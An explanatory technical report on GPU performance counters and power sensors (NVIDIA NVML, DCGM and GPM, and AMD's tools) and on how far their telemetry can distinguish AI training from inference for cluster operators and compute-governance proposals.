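# GPU hardware performance counters and what they reveal about AI workloads

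## How GPUs run AI work and why the counters are of interest

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but data centers now use them to train and run AI models. The same chips also do climate modeling and other scientific work. A GPU has hardware performance counters, which are small circuits that count events such as clock cycles in which a given part of the chip was busy. It also has sensors for power and temperature. Software reads the counters and sensors at regular intervals, and engineers call these readings telemetry.

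Telemetry shows only how busy the parts of the chip are, and contains no program code, training data or model weights (the numbers that a model learns). But different jobs load those parts differently, so telemetry alone may be enough to tell whether a GPU is training a model, answering requests with a finished one (inference), or doing something unrelated to AI. How well that works depends first of all on how the chip does each kind of work.

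### Inside a data-center GPU

The main version of NVIDIA's H100, for example, a GPU introduced in 2022, has 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), processor blocks that work side by side. Each SM has 128 ordinary arithmetic cores and four tensor cores, which multiply small matrices and add up the results (NVIDIA, 2022). On 16-bit numbers, the H100's tensor cores reach about 1,000 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, or 1,000 TFLOP/s, compared with 120 TFLOP/s for the ordinary cores. Tensor cores matter so much for AI because AI models consist largely of matrix multiplications.

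The host computer launches work on the GPU as kernels, which are programs that each do one job, such as a single matrix multiplication. The GPU divides a kernel into blocks of threads and assigns the blocks to its streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which run the threads in groups of 32 called warps. An H100 SM can hold 64 warps at a time, many more than it can run at any instant. Warps often have to wait for data, and the extra ones let the SM switch to another warp in the meantime. An SM full of warps may therefore be computing hard or mostly waiting.

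The data sit mostly in stacks of high-bandwidth memory on the same package as the processor. The H100 NVL, a variant that plugs into a standard server slot, has 94 GB of this memory with a bandwidth of 3.9 TB/s, according to NVIDIA's specifications. NVLink connects the GPU to other NVIDIA GPUs at 600 GB/s, and PCIe connects it to the host computer at 128 GB/s. The GPU's own memory is about six times as fast as NVLink and thirty times as fast as PCIe, so programmers try to keep data as close to the SMs as they can.

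Newer chips keep this layout and enlarge it. The Rubin GPU, which NVIDIA described in 2026, has 224 SMs, up to 288 GB of memory at up to 22 TB/s, and 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth.

### One training step

Training repeats one short cycle thousands or millions of times. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* divides the cycle on a single GPU into three steps: a forward pass, a backward pass and an update of the weights. When training uses several GPUs, they also exchange data with each other.

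In the forward pass, a batch of examples goes through the model layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers, called activations, by its matrix of weights. The program then computes the error between the model's output and the desired output. The GPU keeps many of the activations in memory because the next phase needs them.

The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse and computes the gradients, which describe how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It takes about twice the FLOP of the forward pass. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its activations by its weights, which is one matrix multiplication. The backward pass needs two of the same size, one to compute the gradient for the layer's weights and one to compute the gradient passed to the previous layer. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*,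 treat this extra work as a physical constraint on anyone who wants to hide training, since it consumes energy whatever the software looks like.

After each GPU has processed its share of the batch, the GPUs exchange and combine their gradients so that all of them make the same change to the model. Inside one server this traffic usually runs over NVLink, and between servers it runs over a network. Large models add more traffic because their weights do not fit on one GPU, so developers have to split them across several.

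Last, the optimizer updates the weights. Adam, a common optimizer, stores two running averages for every weight, so the GPU has to read the weights, gradients and averages from memory, do a few operations on each, and write the results back. This phase doesn't use the tensor cores. It is short, but inference has no equivalent phase, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that it made training particularly recognizable in the power draw of an H200.

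### One inference request

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first processes the user's prompt in a phase called prefill. All the prompt's tokens are known from the start, so the GPU can process them together, using the same kind of large matrix multiplications as a forward pass in training. Prefill also fills the key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far.

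The next phase is decode, in which the model generates one token, appends it to the text, and runs again to generate another. In an ordinary (dense) model, each round uses all the weights but processes only one new token per request. To use the weights more efficiently, operators batch requests, generating the next token for many users in the same round.

*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference between prefill and decode by the number of rows in the activation matrix. For a batch of B requests with S tokens per prompt, prefill multiplies matrices with about S × B rows, while decode has only about B. The paper also separates cold prefill, in which the model reads the whole prompt, from warm prefill, in which the start of the prompt is cached from an earlier request and the model reads only the short remainder.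 Warm prefill is common in long chats, and its row count can fall close to that of decode, so the boundary between the two phases depends partly on how much the server has cached.

Serving a request doesn't change the model's weights and involves no backward pass. But prefill is nearly the same computation as the forward pass of training, and a model that spans several GPUs produces NVLink traffic both when it serves users and when it trains. A brief reading that shows busy tensor cores and busy links could therefore come from either inference or training.

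### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

How fast a kernel can run depends on two speeds, that of the arithmetic units and that of the memory. Which of them sets the limit depends on the kernel's arithmetic intensity. Argonne National Laboratory's *Tools Roofline* (2026) defines this as the total FLOP performed divided by the total bytes moved, which for GPU memory means the bytes that actually travel to and from it, after the caches have done their work. The roofline model then puts a ceiling on the kernel's speed:

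attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (arithmetic intensity × peak bytes/s)

On a graph, the ceiling rises with arithmetic intensity and then goes flat. The corner is the balance point, where memory delivers data as fast as the arithmetic units can use it. The H100 NVL has a peak of 835 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers (its specification sheet lists 1,671, which assumes that half of the matrix entries are zeros the chip can skip). Dividing 835 TFLOP/s by the memory bandwidth of 3.9 TB/s gives a balance point of about 214 FLOP per byte. Kernels below that figure are memory-bound, and those above it are compute-bound.

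In a layer whose weights form a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of two-byte numbers, multiplying M rows of activations by the weights takes 2 × M × 4,096² FLOP. If every matrix crosses the memory connection once, the arithmetic intensity is 4,096 × M / (4,096 + 2 × M) FLOP per byte.

| Rows (M) | Where it might occur | FLOP per byte | Ceiling on the H100 NVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decode for one user | 1 | 3.9 TFLOP/s |
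| 32 | Decode for 32 users | 32 | 123 TFLOP/s |
| 239 | Decode for a very large batch | 214 | 835 TFLOP/s |
| 2,048 | Prefill of one 2,048-token prompt | 1,024 | 835 TFLOP/s |
| 4,096 | Training, or prefill of several prompts | 1,365 | 835 TFLOP/s |

The large multiplication in the bottom row is more than six times above the balance point. The one-token decode step is about two hundred times below it, which limits the GPU to less than half a percent of its peak speed.

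A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each occupies 16 GB. Reading the weights once takes about 4.1 milliseconds at 3.9 TB/s, while the arithmetic for one token, roughly two FLOP per weight, would take 0.02 milliseconds at peak throughput. The GPU therefore spends nearly all of the decode step moving data. Batching lets one read of the weights serve several users, but the GPU must also read a separate KV cache for each user. *What is your GPU*, from imec, accordingly describes token generation as almost always limited by memory bandwidth.

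This is why the counters should differ between jobs. Prefill and the forward and backward passes of training should keep the tensor cores busy, while decode should keep the memory busy and leave the tensor cores mostly idle. The optimizer update is also memory-bound, because it performs about a dozen operations per weight but moves more than twenty bytes if the numbers are 32-bit.

The roofline shows an upper limit on performance. It assumes that the chip overlaps computation and data movement perfectly, and real kernels fall short of it for many other reasons too. A position on the graph also doesn't identify the type of job, because a single training step includes operations on both sides of the balance point, and scientific programs can fall on either side.

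### Three kinds of reading

NVIDIA's tools offer three levels of detail, at very different prices.

Collecting device state adds the least overhead. The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) reports it for the GPU as a whole. Rahman and Tajdari used nine NVML measurements: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power draw, temperature, SM and memory clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Reading them once a second did not measurably slow the job. None of the nine directly shows whether the tensor cores are busy.

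Continuous hardware counters do show it. NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) reports measures such as tensor activity (the share of cycles in which the tensor-core pipeline was active), DRAM activity (the same for GPU memory) and NVLink traffic. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the manual for these metrics, recommends them for continuous monitoring of whole clusters and describes them as "interval averages, not a kernel trace". The default interval is one second and the shortest is 100 milliseconds. For the 8-billion-weight model above, a one-second reading averages over more than two hundred rounds of decode. The average can also hide a short optimizer update, unless the training step is long enough for its phases to fall into separate readings. The manual also warns that a high value in one field does not prove that a program is compute-bound or memory-bound.

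Per-kernel profiling gives the most detail. Nsight Compute, a tool for optimizing code, measures each kernel separately and can show why its warps were waiting. Siavashi and colleagues used it to trace low utilization in decode to several distinct causes that a single utilization percentage can't distinguish. It is poorly suited to permanent monitoring. Rahman and Tajdari cite a monitoring scheme that relied on it and added 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take at least 13 hours. Nsight Compute also needs the same counters as DCGM, so operators have to pause DCGM's collection while it runs.

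### Who wants to tell workloads apart

GPU operators are interested in the counters because they pay for expensive chips and want to know whether the chips are doing useful work. Utilization figures help them decide how many GPUs to buy and how many requests to batch together. The counters are also of interest for AI policy, because several proposals would limit or register large training runs, and these need a way to establish that a training run is taking place.

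Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early and detailed scheme that does not use performance counters. Firmware on each chip would occasionally record a snapshot of the weights in memory, and inspectors would later check the snapshots against the developer's records of its training runs. But the same chips also run jobs like climate models, and Shavit saw "no straightforward way" to determine whether a chip was training a neural network and so ought to be recording. Some share of the chips would have to be exempt until someone found a reliable method. Classifying workloads by their telemetry would provide such a method.

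In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies that rent out computing power should identify large training runs. They argued that a provider can determine a workload's type and how much computing it used from "non-confidential information, to which compute providers largely already have access". In six interviews, commercial providers said they often already collect such technical data to understand customers' workloads and improve their services. Under the proposal, a provider would gather labeled examples on its own hardware, set thresholds or train a classifier, ask large customers to declare what they are running, and check the declarations automatically. Staff would follow up when the classifier's result was uncertain.

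Heim and colleagues expected that "core utilization will tend to be constant for training" and typically variable for inference. Counters that separate operations by numerical precision would help distinguish AI from most scientific computing, because AI tends to use fewer bits per number. They conceded that such close telemetry on an individual customer "is unusual" and would need clear terms of service, and that it is hard to collect on bare-metal machines, where the customer controls all the software. They were writing about frontier-scale training in 2024 and did not test their expectations on such runs. Whether training looks steady also depends on the measurement interval, since an average over many steps smooths out the pauses for gradient exchange that a faster reading would catch.

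The paper's case study was US Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The government rescinded the order in January 2025, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists workload classification among the available monitoring mechanisms, while noting that accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several providers. Rahman and Tajdari point to a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues for an international agreement that would restrict training above certain thresholds but allow inference. Enforcing such an agreement would require distinguishing the two.

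All of these uses require far more accuracy than tuning a server does. Heim and colleagues knew of classifiers that had reached about 95% accuracy on research datasets, but thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice because of the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. If 5% of non-training jobs were wrongly flagged, a provider hosting a thousand non-training jobs would flag fifty of them.

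## What NVIDIA's NVML and DCGM counters measure

GPU utilization, the reading GPU users know best, comes from NVML, and NVIDIA's command-line tool nvidia-smi prints it for every GPU in a machine. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, a reference page for an open-source cluster toolkit, defines it as the percentage of time in which one or more kernels were executing. It doesn't measure how much of the chip those kernels use, so a kernel that occupies one of an H100's 132 SMs for a full second produces the same 100% reading as one that fills all 132. The reading can also stay high while a program is stalled or synchronizing, according to the Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, which accompanies a monitoring dashboard. NVML's memory utilization has a similar weakness because it measures the share of time in which the memory controller was active, not the amount of data moved or memory in use.

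*Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) compared several readings with the power draw of 208 H100s at RWTH Aachen University over four weeks. Power draw is a reasonable, though imperfect, measure of how hard a chip is working. GPU utilization from nvidia-smi had a correlation of 0.79 with power draw, while SM activity from the hardware counters had a correlation of 0.95.

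### What each DCGM field counts

DCGM identifies its metrics by field number. The numbers are safer to use than the names because several fields have two names in NVIDIA's documents. For example, field 1002 is PROF_SM_ACTIVE in one document and PROF_SM_UTIL_RATIO in another. The definitions below combine those in NVIDIA's profiling manual and its *Field Identifiers*, the catalogue of all DCGM fields.

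| Field | Metric | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1001 | Graphics engine activity | Share of time in which a program was attached to the GPU and the graphics or compute pipeline was busy |
| 1002 | SM activity | Share of cycles in which an SM held at least one warp, averaged over all SMs |
| 1003 | SM occupancy | Warps resident on an SM as a share of the most it can hold |
| 1004 | Tensor activity | Share of cycles in which any tensor-core pipeline was active |
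| 1005 | DRAM activity | Share of cycles in which data moved to or from GPU memory |
| 1006 | FP64 activity | Share of cycles in which the ordinary 64-bit floating-point pipeline was active |
| 1007 | FP32 activity | The same for the pipeline that handles 32-bit floating-point and integer operations |
| 1008 | FP16 activity | The same for ordinary 16-bit operations, excluding those on tensor cores |
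| 1009, 1010 | PCIe bytes | Data sent and received over PCIe, including packet headers |
| 1011, 1012 | NVLink bytes | Data sent and received over NVLink |

Graphics engine activity is the closest of these to GPU utilization, because it also ignores how much of the chip is in use. SM activity accounts for that. It is 0.2 whether a kernel occupies a fifth of the SMs for the whole interval or all of them for a fifth of the interval. NVIDIA considers a value of 0.8 or more necessary for using a GPU effectively, but not sufficient, because a warp waiting for data counts as active. A value below 0.5 probably means the GPU is being used poorly.

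SM occupancy is harder to interpret because more resident warps help a memory-bound program but may not help a compute-bound one. In the Aachen data, occupancy had a correlation of 0.84 with power, lower than that of SM activity.

NVIDIA says DRAM activity peaks at about 0.8 in practice, not 1, so a job at 0.75 has almost saturated the memory bandwidth.

Each arithmetic pipeline's activity value is relative to that pipeline's own maximum, so equal values can mean very different amounts of arithmetic. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100 SM can do 4,096 FLOP per cycle on its tensor cores with 16-bit numbers, but only 256 on its ordinary cores with 32-bit numbers. A tensor activity of 0.1 therefore represents more arithmetic than an FP32 activity of 1.0.

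According to NVIDIA's profiling manual, NVLink byte counts exclude protocol headers, but according to its catalogue, they include them. This discrepancy matters little for recognizing a workload, but it would affect an exact calculation of how much data a training job exchanged.

### Which number formats the counters separate

Heim and colleagues hoped that counters for different numerical precisions would help distinguish AI from scientific computing, and the counters do help for 64-bit arithmetic, which is common in scientific programs and very rare in AI. Doing this arithmetic on the ordinary cores raises FP64 activity. For the tensor cores, the catalogue has separate fields for three types of instruction: 1013 for integers (IMMA), 1014 for 16-bit floating-point numbers (HMMA) and 1015 for 64-bit ones (DFMA). Field 1087 is a raw cycle count for DMMA, another 64-bit tensor instruction.

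The fields are much less informative about the formats that AI developers use. Recent GPUs can multiply matrices of 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers (FP8 and FP4), which developers use for both training and inference, but NVIDIA's catalogue has no field for either. The Kempner Institute lists a field for FP8 tensor work, which its dashboard displays "if available", but that name isn't in NVIDIA's catalogue. An observer might suspect FP8 when total tensor activity is higher than the three separate fields can account for, but this would be a guess because the catalogue doesn't specify which of them, if any, include FP8.

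Even the 16-bit field doesn't always match the format the programmer chose. Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA found that the company's matrix library sometimes runs operations in TF32, a shortened 32-bit format, through the 16-bit pipeline. So the fields can reveal heavy 64-bit arithmetic, but they can't reliably distinguish, for example, a model running in FP8 from one running in a 16-bit format.

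### What a tensor activity of 0.2 can mean

A tensor-activity value is an average over all the SMs and the whole interval, so different situations can produce the same value. NVIDIA uses 0.2 as its example. The table adds the SM activity and graphics engine activity that each situation would produce over one second, assuming a constant clock and no other work on the GPU. The last row shows one of many possible mixtures.

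| What the GPU did during the second | Tensor activity | SM activity | Graphics engine activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the SMs ran tensor instructions at full rate, and the others were empty | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| All SMs held warps throughout, and their tensor cores were active in a fifth of the cycles | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All SMs ran tensor instructions at full rate for 0.2 seconds, and then the GPU was idle | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
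| Half of the SMs ran tensor instructions at 40% of the full rate, and the others were empty | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

An SM activity of 1.0 means the whole chip had work but seldom used its tensor cores. An SM activity of 0.2 could come from either a small kernel that ran all the time or a large one that ran briefly. Graphics engine activity distinguishes the two cases. Shorter intervals would too. With readings every 100 milliseconds, the brief burst would appear as about two full readings followed by eight empty ones.

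When all the SMs have work but the tensor cores are mostly idle, other fields can suggest why. High DRAM activity suggests that warps are waiting for memory, as in decode, and high FP32 activity suggests that the work is running on the ordinary cores.

Low tensor-core activity doesn't rule out training. Pedersen and colleagues found that 608 training jobs on H100s at a commercial cluster used an average of 25% of the chip's peak tensor throughput. They also describe a robotics model training on 256 H100s whose tensor cores were idle for most of each step. A debugging option left on by mistake made the GPUs run slow checks through their host computers every time they exchanged data. Removing it raised tensor throughput 2.5 times. A rule that recognized training only by busy tensor cores could have missed this job until the engineers fixed it.

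### From tensor activity to FLOP per second

Tensor activity can be higher than the percentage of peak speed a GPU achieves. NVIDIA's dcgmproftester program puts a known load on a GPU so that operators can check the counters. In NVIDIA's example, it runs 16-bit matrix multiplications on an A100 for ten seconds. Tensor activity settles at about 0.93, or 93%, but the measured throughput is about 253 TFLOP/s, which is about 81% of the A100's peak of 312 TFLOP/s.

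The explanation is that tensor activity is a share of cycles, and cycles vary in length. The peak figure assumes that the A100 runs at its maximum clock of 1,410 MHz:

108 SMs × 2,048 FLOP per cycle × 1,410 million cycles per second = 312 TFLOP/s

When a GPU approaches its power or temperature limit, it lowers its clock speed, so it completes fewer cycles per second but does as much work in each one. NVIDIA's example doesn't give the clock speed, but an average of about 1,230 MHz would explain the entire gap, since 0.93 × (1,230 / 1,410) × 312 comes to 253 TFLOP/s.

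Pedersen and colleagues make this correction the basis of a general method. In the notation used here:

FLOP/s ≈ tensor activity × (actual clock / maximum clock) × peak FLOP/s

They call the product of the first two factors overall FLOP utilization. The correction can be large. During a sustained multiplication of large 16-bit matrices, an H100's clock averaged 1,352 MHz. The maximum for its tensor cores in the common AI formats is 1,830 MHz, so even tensor cores that never paused would have reached only 74% of peak. The rest of the SM can run at 1,980 MHz, and dividing by that figure instead would underestimate the throughput by about 8%.

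The last factor in the formula, peak FLOP/s, causes a different problem because it depends on the number format. At the maximum clock, a tensor activity of 0.4 on an H100 corresponds to 396 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 791 TFLOP/s for FP8, and the counters don't show which format was used. If a regulator used telemetry to add up a customer's computation and compare it with a legal threshold like 10²⁶ FLOP, the total for H100s would be uncertain by a factor of two, unless the customer's declaration or other evidence settled the format. On the newer GB200, where FP4 has four times the peak of 16-bit arithmetic, the factor could be four.

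The number format also affects tensor activity. Pedersen and colleagues followed a language model's training on 6,144 GB200s for 711 hours. Training normally used a mix of 16-bit, FP8 and FP4 numbers, but the engineers sometimes switched to 16-bit alone for debugging. Throughput then stayed about the same, but the utilization computed from the counters rose because the GPUs did less work in each active cycle. A tensor activity threshold set for one format could therefore be wrong for the same model in another.

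### How accurate the conversion is

Pedersen and colleagues first tested their formula on single matrix multiplications. For each combination of GPU and number format, they ran 500 multiplications of random sizes, for five minutes each, and compared the utilization from the counters with the actual throughput. The average error ranged from 0.6 percentage points for FP8 on the GB200 to 3.5 points for TF32 on the H100. The estimates were usually too high, mainly because the GPU pads matrices to fit its hardware and the counters include the padding. After they corrected for this, the average error was at most 1.2 points for every combination.

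The 608 training jobs were a harder test than one multiplication repeated for five minutes. The researchers compared each job's counter-based utilization with the figure computed by the training software, which divides the FLOP that the model should need by the time taken. The correlation was only 0.53. The two figures for a job differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, even though their averages over all jobs were almost identical.

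Some of the disagreement came from errors in the software. In one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54% utilization, while the counters showed 26%. The software had used four times the actual width for parts of the model in its calculation, and after a correction it reported 18%. Excluding 82 jobs affected by this or a similar error raised the correlation to 0.78.

After Pedersen and colleagues excluded the 82 jobs, the two figures still differed by more than ten points in 16.7% of the remainder. In the 288-GPU job, the corrected figure was also seven points below the counters. These results don't fully support their conclusion that significant disagreements "consistently traced back" to errors in the software's FLOP count. Part of the gap is expected, because the counters include all tensor-core work, while the software usually counts only the forward and backward passes. But a single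 job's total could still be well off even when the number format is known.

Long averages are more dependable than single readings. On the 6,144-GPU training run, the correlation between the two figures was 0.72 for individual readings and 0.98 when the researchers averaged the readings within each of the 174 jobs. Single readings are noisy partly because DCGM averages tensor activity over the interval but reads the clock at a single instant. In the H100 test above, the clock moved between 1,201 and 1,558 MHz, so one reading could distort an estimate by 15%. The distortion was usually much smaller, since the standard deviation was 32 MHz. Over 50 minutes on a GB200 it hardly mattered, and readings taken every 30 seconds were accurate to within about 0.2 points. A classifier that has to decide after five seconds benefits less from averaging.

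### How DCGM collects the counters

DCGM's sampling interval has a minimum of 100 milliseconds and also a practical maximum. According to Pedersen and colleagues, the tensor-activity counter averages over at most 30 seconds, so readings taken further apart than that don't give a true average.

A GPU can't always measure everything at the same time. Older GPUs support only certain combinations of counters, which DCGM lists as groups. On the T4, an inference GPU from 2018, DCGM can collect SM activity, SM occupancy, tensor activity, FP32 activity, DRAM activity and link traffic together, but FP64 activity and FP16 activity each need a separate pass. On the V100, DCGM can't collect SM activity and tensor activity together.

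If a user requests metrics that can't be collected together, DCGM multiplexes them, which means that it measures one group at a time and estimates each metric from the part of the time it was measured. NVIDIA warns that this produces zeros at high sampling rates, because some intervals end before DCGM has measured every group. These zeros look the same as zeros from an idle pipeline, so on a V100 sampled ten times a second, a run of zeros in tensor activity might mean that the job doesn't use tensor cores, or only that DCGM was measuring other metrics. Anyone training a workload classifier on such data needs to know which fields were multiplexed, because the classifier may otherwise learn patterns caused by the monitoring schedule.

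Developer profilers such as Nsight Compute cause a different kind of gap, because DCGM has to pause while they run. The pause affects every GPU that the DCGM service manages and every program that reads from the service, even if the developer is profiling only one GPU. During the pause, DCGM publishes blank values, which software can distinguish from zeros. Starting the service with access to these counters requires administrator privileges.

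Collecting the DCGM counters appears to add very little overhead, although few measurements are available. NVIDIA describes the overhead as low without giving a figure, and Pedersen and colleagues say there is none. Rahman and Tajdari found that monitoring didn't measurably slow a job, but they used NVML's basic readings, not the DCGM counters. NVIDIA engineers collected the counters throughout a month-long training run on thousands of GPUs, which they probably wouldn't have done if it had slowed training much.

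### Partitioned GPUs

With Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), an operator can split one GPU into as many as seven partitions, each with its own SMs and memory, and give them to different users. DCGM reports each partition's activity relative to that partition's SMs, and the whole GPU's activity relative to all the SMs available for partitioning. In NVIDIA's example, an A100 is split into two partitions of 42 SMs each, which together use 84 of the 98 available SMs, or 85.7%. Under a full test load, tensor activity is about 0.95 for each partition but about 0.82 for the whole GPU, because the whole-GPU value also counts the 14 unused SMs.

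If only one of the two partitions were under load, the figure for the whole GPU would be about 0.41. An observer who saw only that figure couldn't tell whether one user was training a model at full speed or two users were each running something lighter, so monitoring for policy purposes would need the values for each partition.

In a 2024 post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported SM activity above 100% on a partitioned A100. It's unclear from one post how common this is, but a monitoring system should at least check for values outside the possible range.

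### The newer GPM interface

NVML's GPM interface, added in October 2022, shows whether the tensor cores are busy, which the library's basic readings don't. It works on NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and on later GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *GPM Functions*, a program takes two samples more than 100 milliseconds apart, and NVML calculates the averages for the time between them. A program can also sample individual MIG partitions.

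NVIDIA's *GPM Enums* lists largely the same metrics as DCGM, again without a separate one for FP8 or FP4. It defines the memory metric as the percentage of theoretical maximum bandwidth in use, whereas DCGM's is the share of cycles with any traffic.

GPM needs no software beyond the normal driver, and Wassermann and colleagues saw no interference with DCGM or the Nsight profilers. Its underlying counters accumulate continuously, so they include short bursts of work that occur between samples. The older NVML readings can miss these bursts. When the Aachen researchers took readings every 90 seconds during a short job, the older PCIe reading stayed at or near zero, while GPM recorded the transfers. However, the GPM values arrived one interval late when nvidia-smi collected them.

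In January 2026 Wassermann and colleagues regretted that users couldn't read the accumulated totals directly. NVIDIA's list now includes totals since the last reboot for SM cycles, tensor cycles of each type and link traffic, and DCGM provides most of these totals as fields 1084 to 1096. They could be more useful than a stream of averages for measuring how much computation a customer has used. Subtracting Monday's total of tensor cycles from Friday's gives the tensor work done between the two readings, even if other readings were missed, as long as the machine hasn't restarted in between.

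### The Aachen comparison with Nsight Compute

In the GPM data, Wassermann and colleagues found that SM activity and tensor activity were sometimes higher than GPU utilization, although an SM can't hold a warp when no kernel is running. The clock was again the cause, because GPU utilization is a share of time, while SM activity and tensor activity are shares of cycles. A GPU that lowers its clock when idle goes through few cycles during that time, so idle time lowers the two activity metrics less than it lowers GPU utilization.

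If a kernel fills every SM for half a second at 1,980 MHz and the GPU then idles for half a second at 345 MHz, the busy half contains 990 million cycles and the idle half about 173 million. GPU utilization is 50%, but SM activity is 85%. The effect is greatest for jobs that run in bursts, with pauses long enough for the clock to drop, such as serving a chatbot with few users. These jobs look busier, and so more like steady jobs, than they are.

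To check the counters, the researchers ran the chemistry program VeloxChem, the linear-algebra benchmark HPL and the SPEChpc 2021 suite of scientific applications, each on a single GPU, and compared the GPM values with those from Nsight Compute. The raw values differed by 28 percentage points on average for SM activity and by 9 points for SM occupancy. They then corrected the values for idle time and clock changes:

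corrected SM activity = (average clock × raw SM activity) / (clock during kernels × share of time with a kernel running)

In one worked example, a GPU with a raw SM activity of 30% ran kernels 60% of the time. Its clock averaged 1,634.5 MHz overall and an estimated 1,850 MHz during kernels, so the corrected SM activity is 44%. With this correction, the average differences fell to 2.3 points for SM activity and 1.0 point for occupancy.

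The raw values from GPM and Nsight Compute differ greatly because GPM averages over the whole interval, including the time between kernels, while Nsight Compute measures only the kernels. After the researchers converted one measurement into the other, the two agreed closely, so the raw difference isn't evidence of faulty counters. The test covered only scientific programs and benchmarks, not AI models, and didn't include tensor activity.

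The raw value may even be better for classifying workloads, because the pauses between kernels help make a job recognizable. It is important to use the same version of the value throughout and to record the clock alongside it.

### How often the power sensor measures

Several workload classifiers rely on power draw because it is available even where the hardware counters are not. NVIDIA's sensor updates less often than many users assume. *PowerSensor3* (2025), a paper on an external power meter, reports that NVIDIA GPUs produce about ten new power readings per second, even with the option that NVIDIA describes as instantaneous.

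In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) investigated how much time each power reading covers. They tested more than 70 GPUs, from the oldest with any power reporting up to the H100, by running a load that switched between high and low power at a controlled rate. They then compared the readings with the known pattern of the load to work out the period over which the sensor averaged.

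| GPU and reading | New value every | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, instantaneous reading | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, default reading | 100 ms | 1 second |

On the A100, and on the H100 with the instantaneous reading, the sensor does not measure power for three quarters of the running time. Yang and colleagues ran the same kernel four times in 325 milliseconds on an A100, and the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts. An optimizer update that takes 50 milliseconds might fall entirely within the unmeasured part of the cycle. The default reading on the H100 covers the full running time, but it smooths out changes in power that last much less than a second.

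Regular workloads can also create false patterns in the readings. When the test load repeated at almost the same rate as the sensor, the A100's readings swung slowly up and down. A training run whose steps take about 100 milliseconds could produce the same effect. Users can't prevent it by choosing when to start, because the sensor's cycle begins when the machine boots. For a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, the standard deviation of the error in measured energy reached 30%. Adding short delays, so that different parts of the load fell into the quarter of each cycle that the sensor measures, reduced the standard deviation to below 5%.

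The readings also vary between individual cards. NVIDIA claims an accuracy of 5 watts, but on the cards they could connect to an external meter, Yang and colleagues found an error proportional to the power, mostly within 5%. On a GPU drawing 700 watts, 5% would be 35 watts. The error stays nearly constant for any one card, so comparisons between jobs on the same GPU are sound. A classifier that relies on absolute watts could be less accurate on another card, even one of the same model.

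Driver updates can also change the power readings. On most GPUs of the A100's generation, though not on the A100 itself, the default reading was an average over one second until early 2023. One driver version then shortened the averaging window to 100 milliseconds, and later versions restored it to one second. Two power logs from identical GPUs may therefore show different amounts of detail because their drivers differ. Wassermann and colleagues instead calculated average power from NVML's running total of energy consumption, which DCGM also provides as field 156. This works well for averages over a minute or more, but it can't show power use during the short phases within a training step.

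## Equivalent counters on AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei chips

NVML and DCGM work only with NVIDIA GPUs. AMD has its own monitoring software for its GPUs, as do Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei for their other kinds of AI chip. All five companies' tools report how busy a chip is overall, but only some let an operator see how busy its matrix units (the equivalent of NVIDIA's tensor cores) are without running a profiler.

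In the table, "continuous" means that the vendor's ordinary monitoring software reports the value while jobs run, and "profiler" means that someone has to profile the job to get it. "Absent" means that the vendor's documents discussed below don't list the value, though another tool might provide it.

| Reading | AMD Instinct | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium | Intel Gaudi | Huawei Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
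| Compute-unit activity | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous |
| Matrix-unit activity | Profiler counter, off by default | Profiler; continuous only for the whole core | Profiler; total FLOP/s is continuous | Unclear | Absent |
| Memory bandwidth | Continuous as activity; bytes are a profiler counter | Continuous | Profiler | Unclear | Continuous |
| Chip-to-chip links | Continuous | Absent | Profiler (duration of exchanges) | Unclear | Continuous |
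| Host link | Continuous on MI300 series | Transfer delays only | Absent | Continuous | Continuous |
| Power | Continuous | Absent | Continuous, about once a minute | Continuous | Continuous |

### AMD

AMD's counterpart to NVML is the AMD SMI library. For clusters, AMD offers the Device Metrics Exporter, which publishes basic device state and, optionally, hardware counters. The basic readings in AMD's *List of Available Metrics* include compute and memory engine activity, power, temperature, PCIe bandwidth, and traffic on XGMI, AMD's equivalent of NVLink.

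The exporter's hardware counters have names that begin with GPU_PROF. They include the utilization of the matrix units, which AMD calls MFMA units, the kilobytes read from and written to GPU memory, and the numbers of 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit operations. The 64-bit count could help identify scientific programs, but the 8-bit and 4-bit formats common in AI have no separate counts. NVIDIA's fields lack them too. AMD leaves all these counters off by default. An operator can turn them on for one machine or a whole cluster, but the hardware supports only one profiler at a time, so they have to be off whenever a developer profiles an application.

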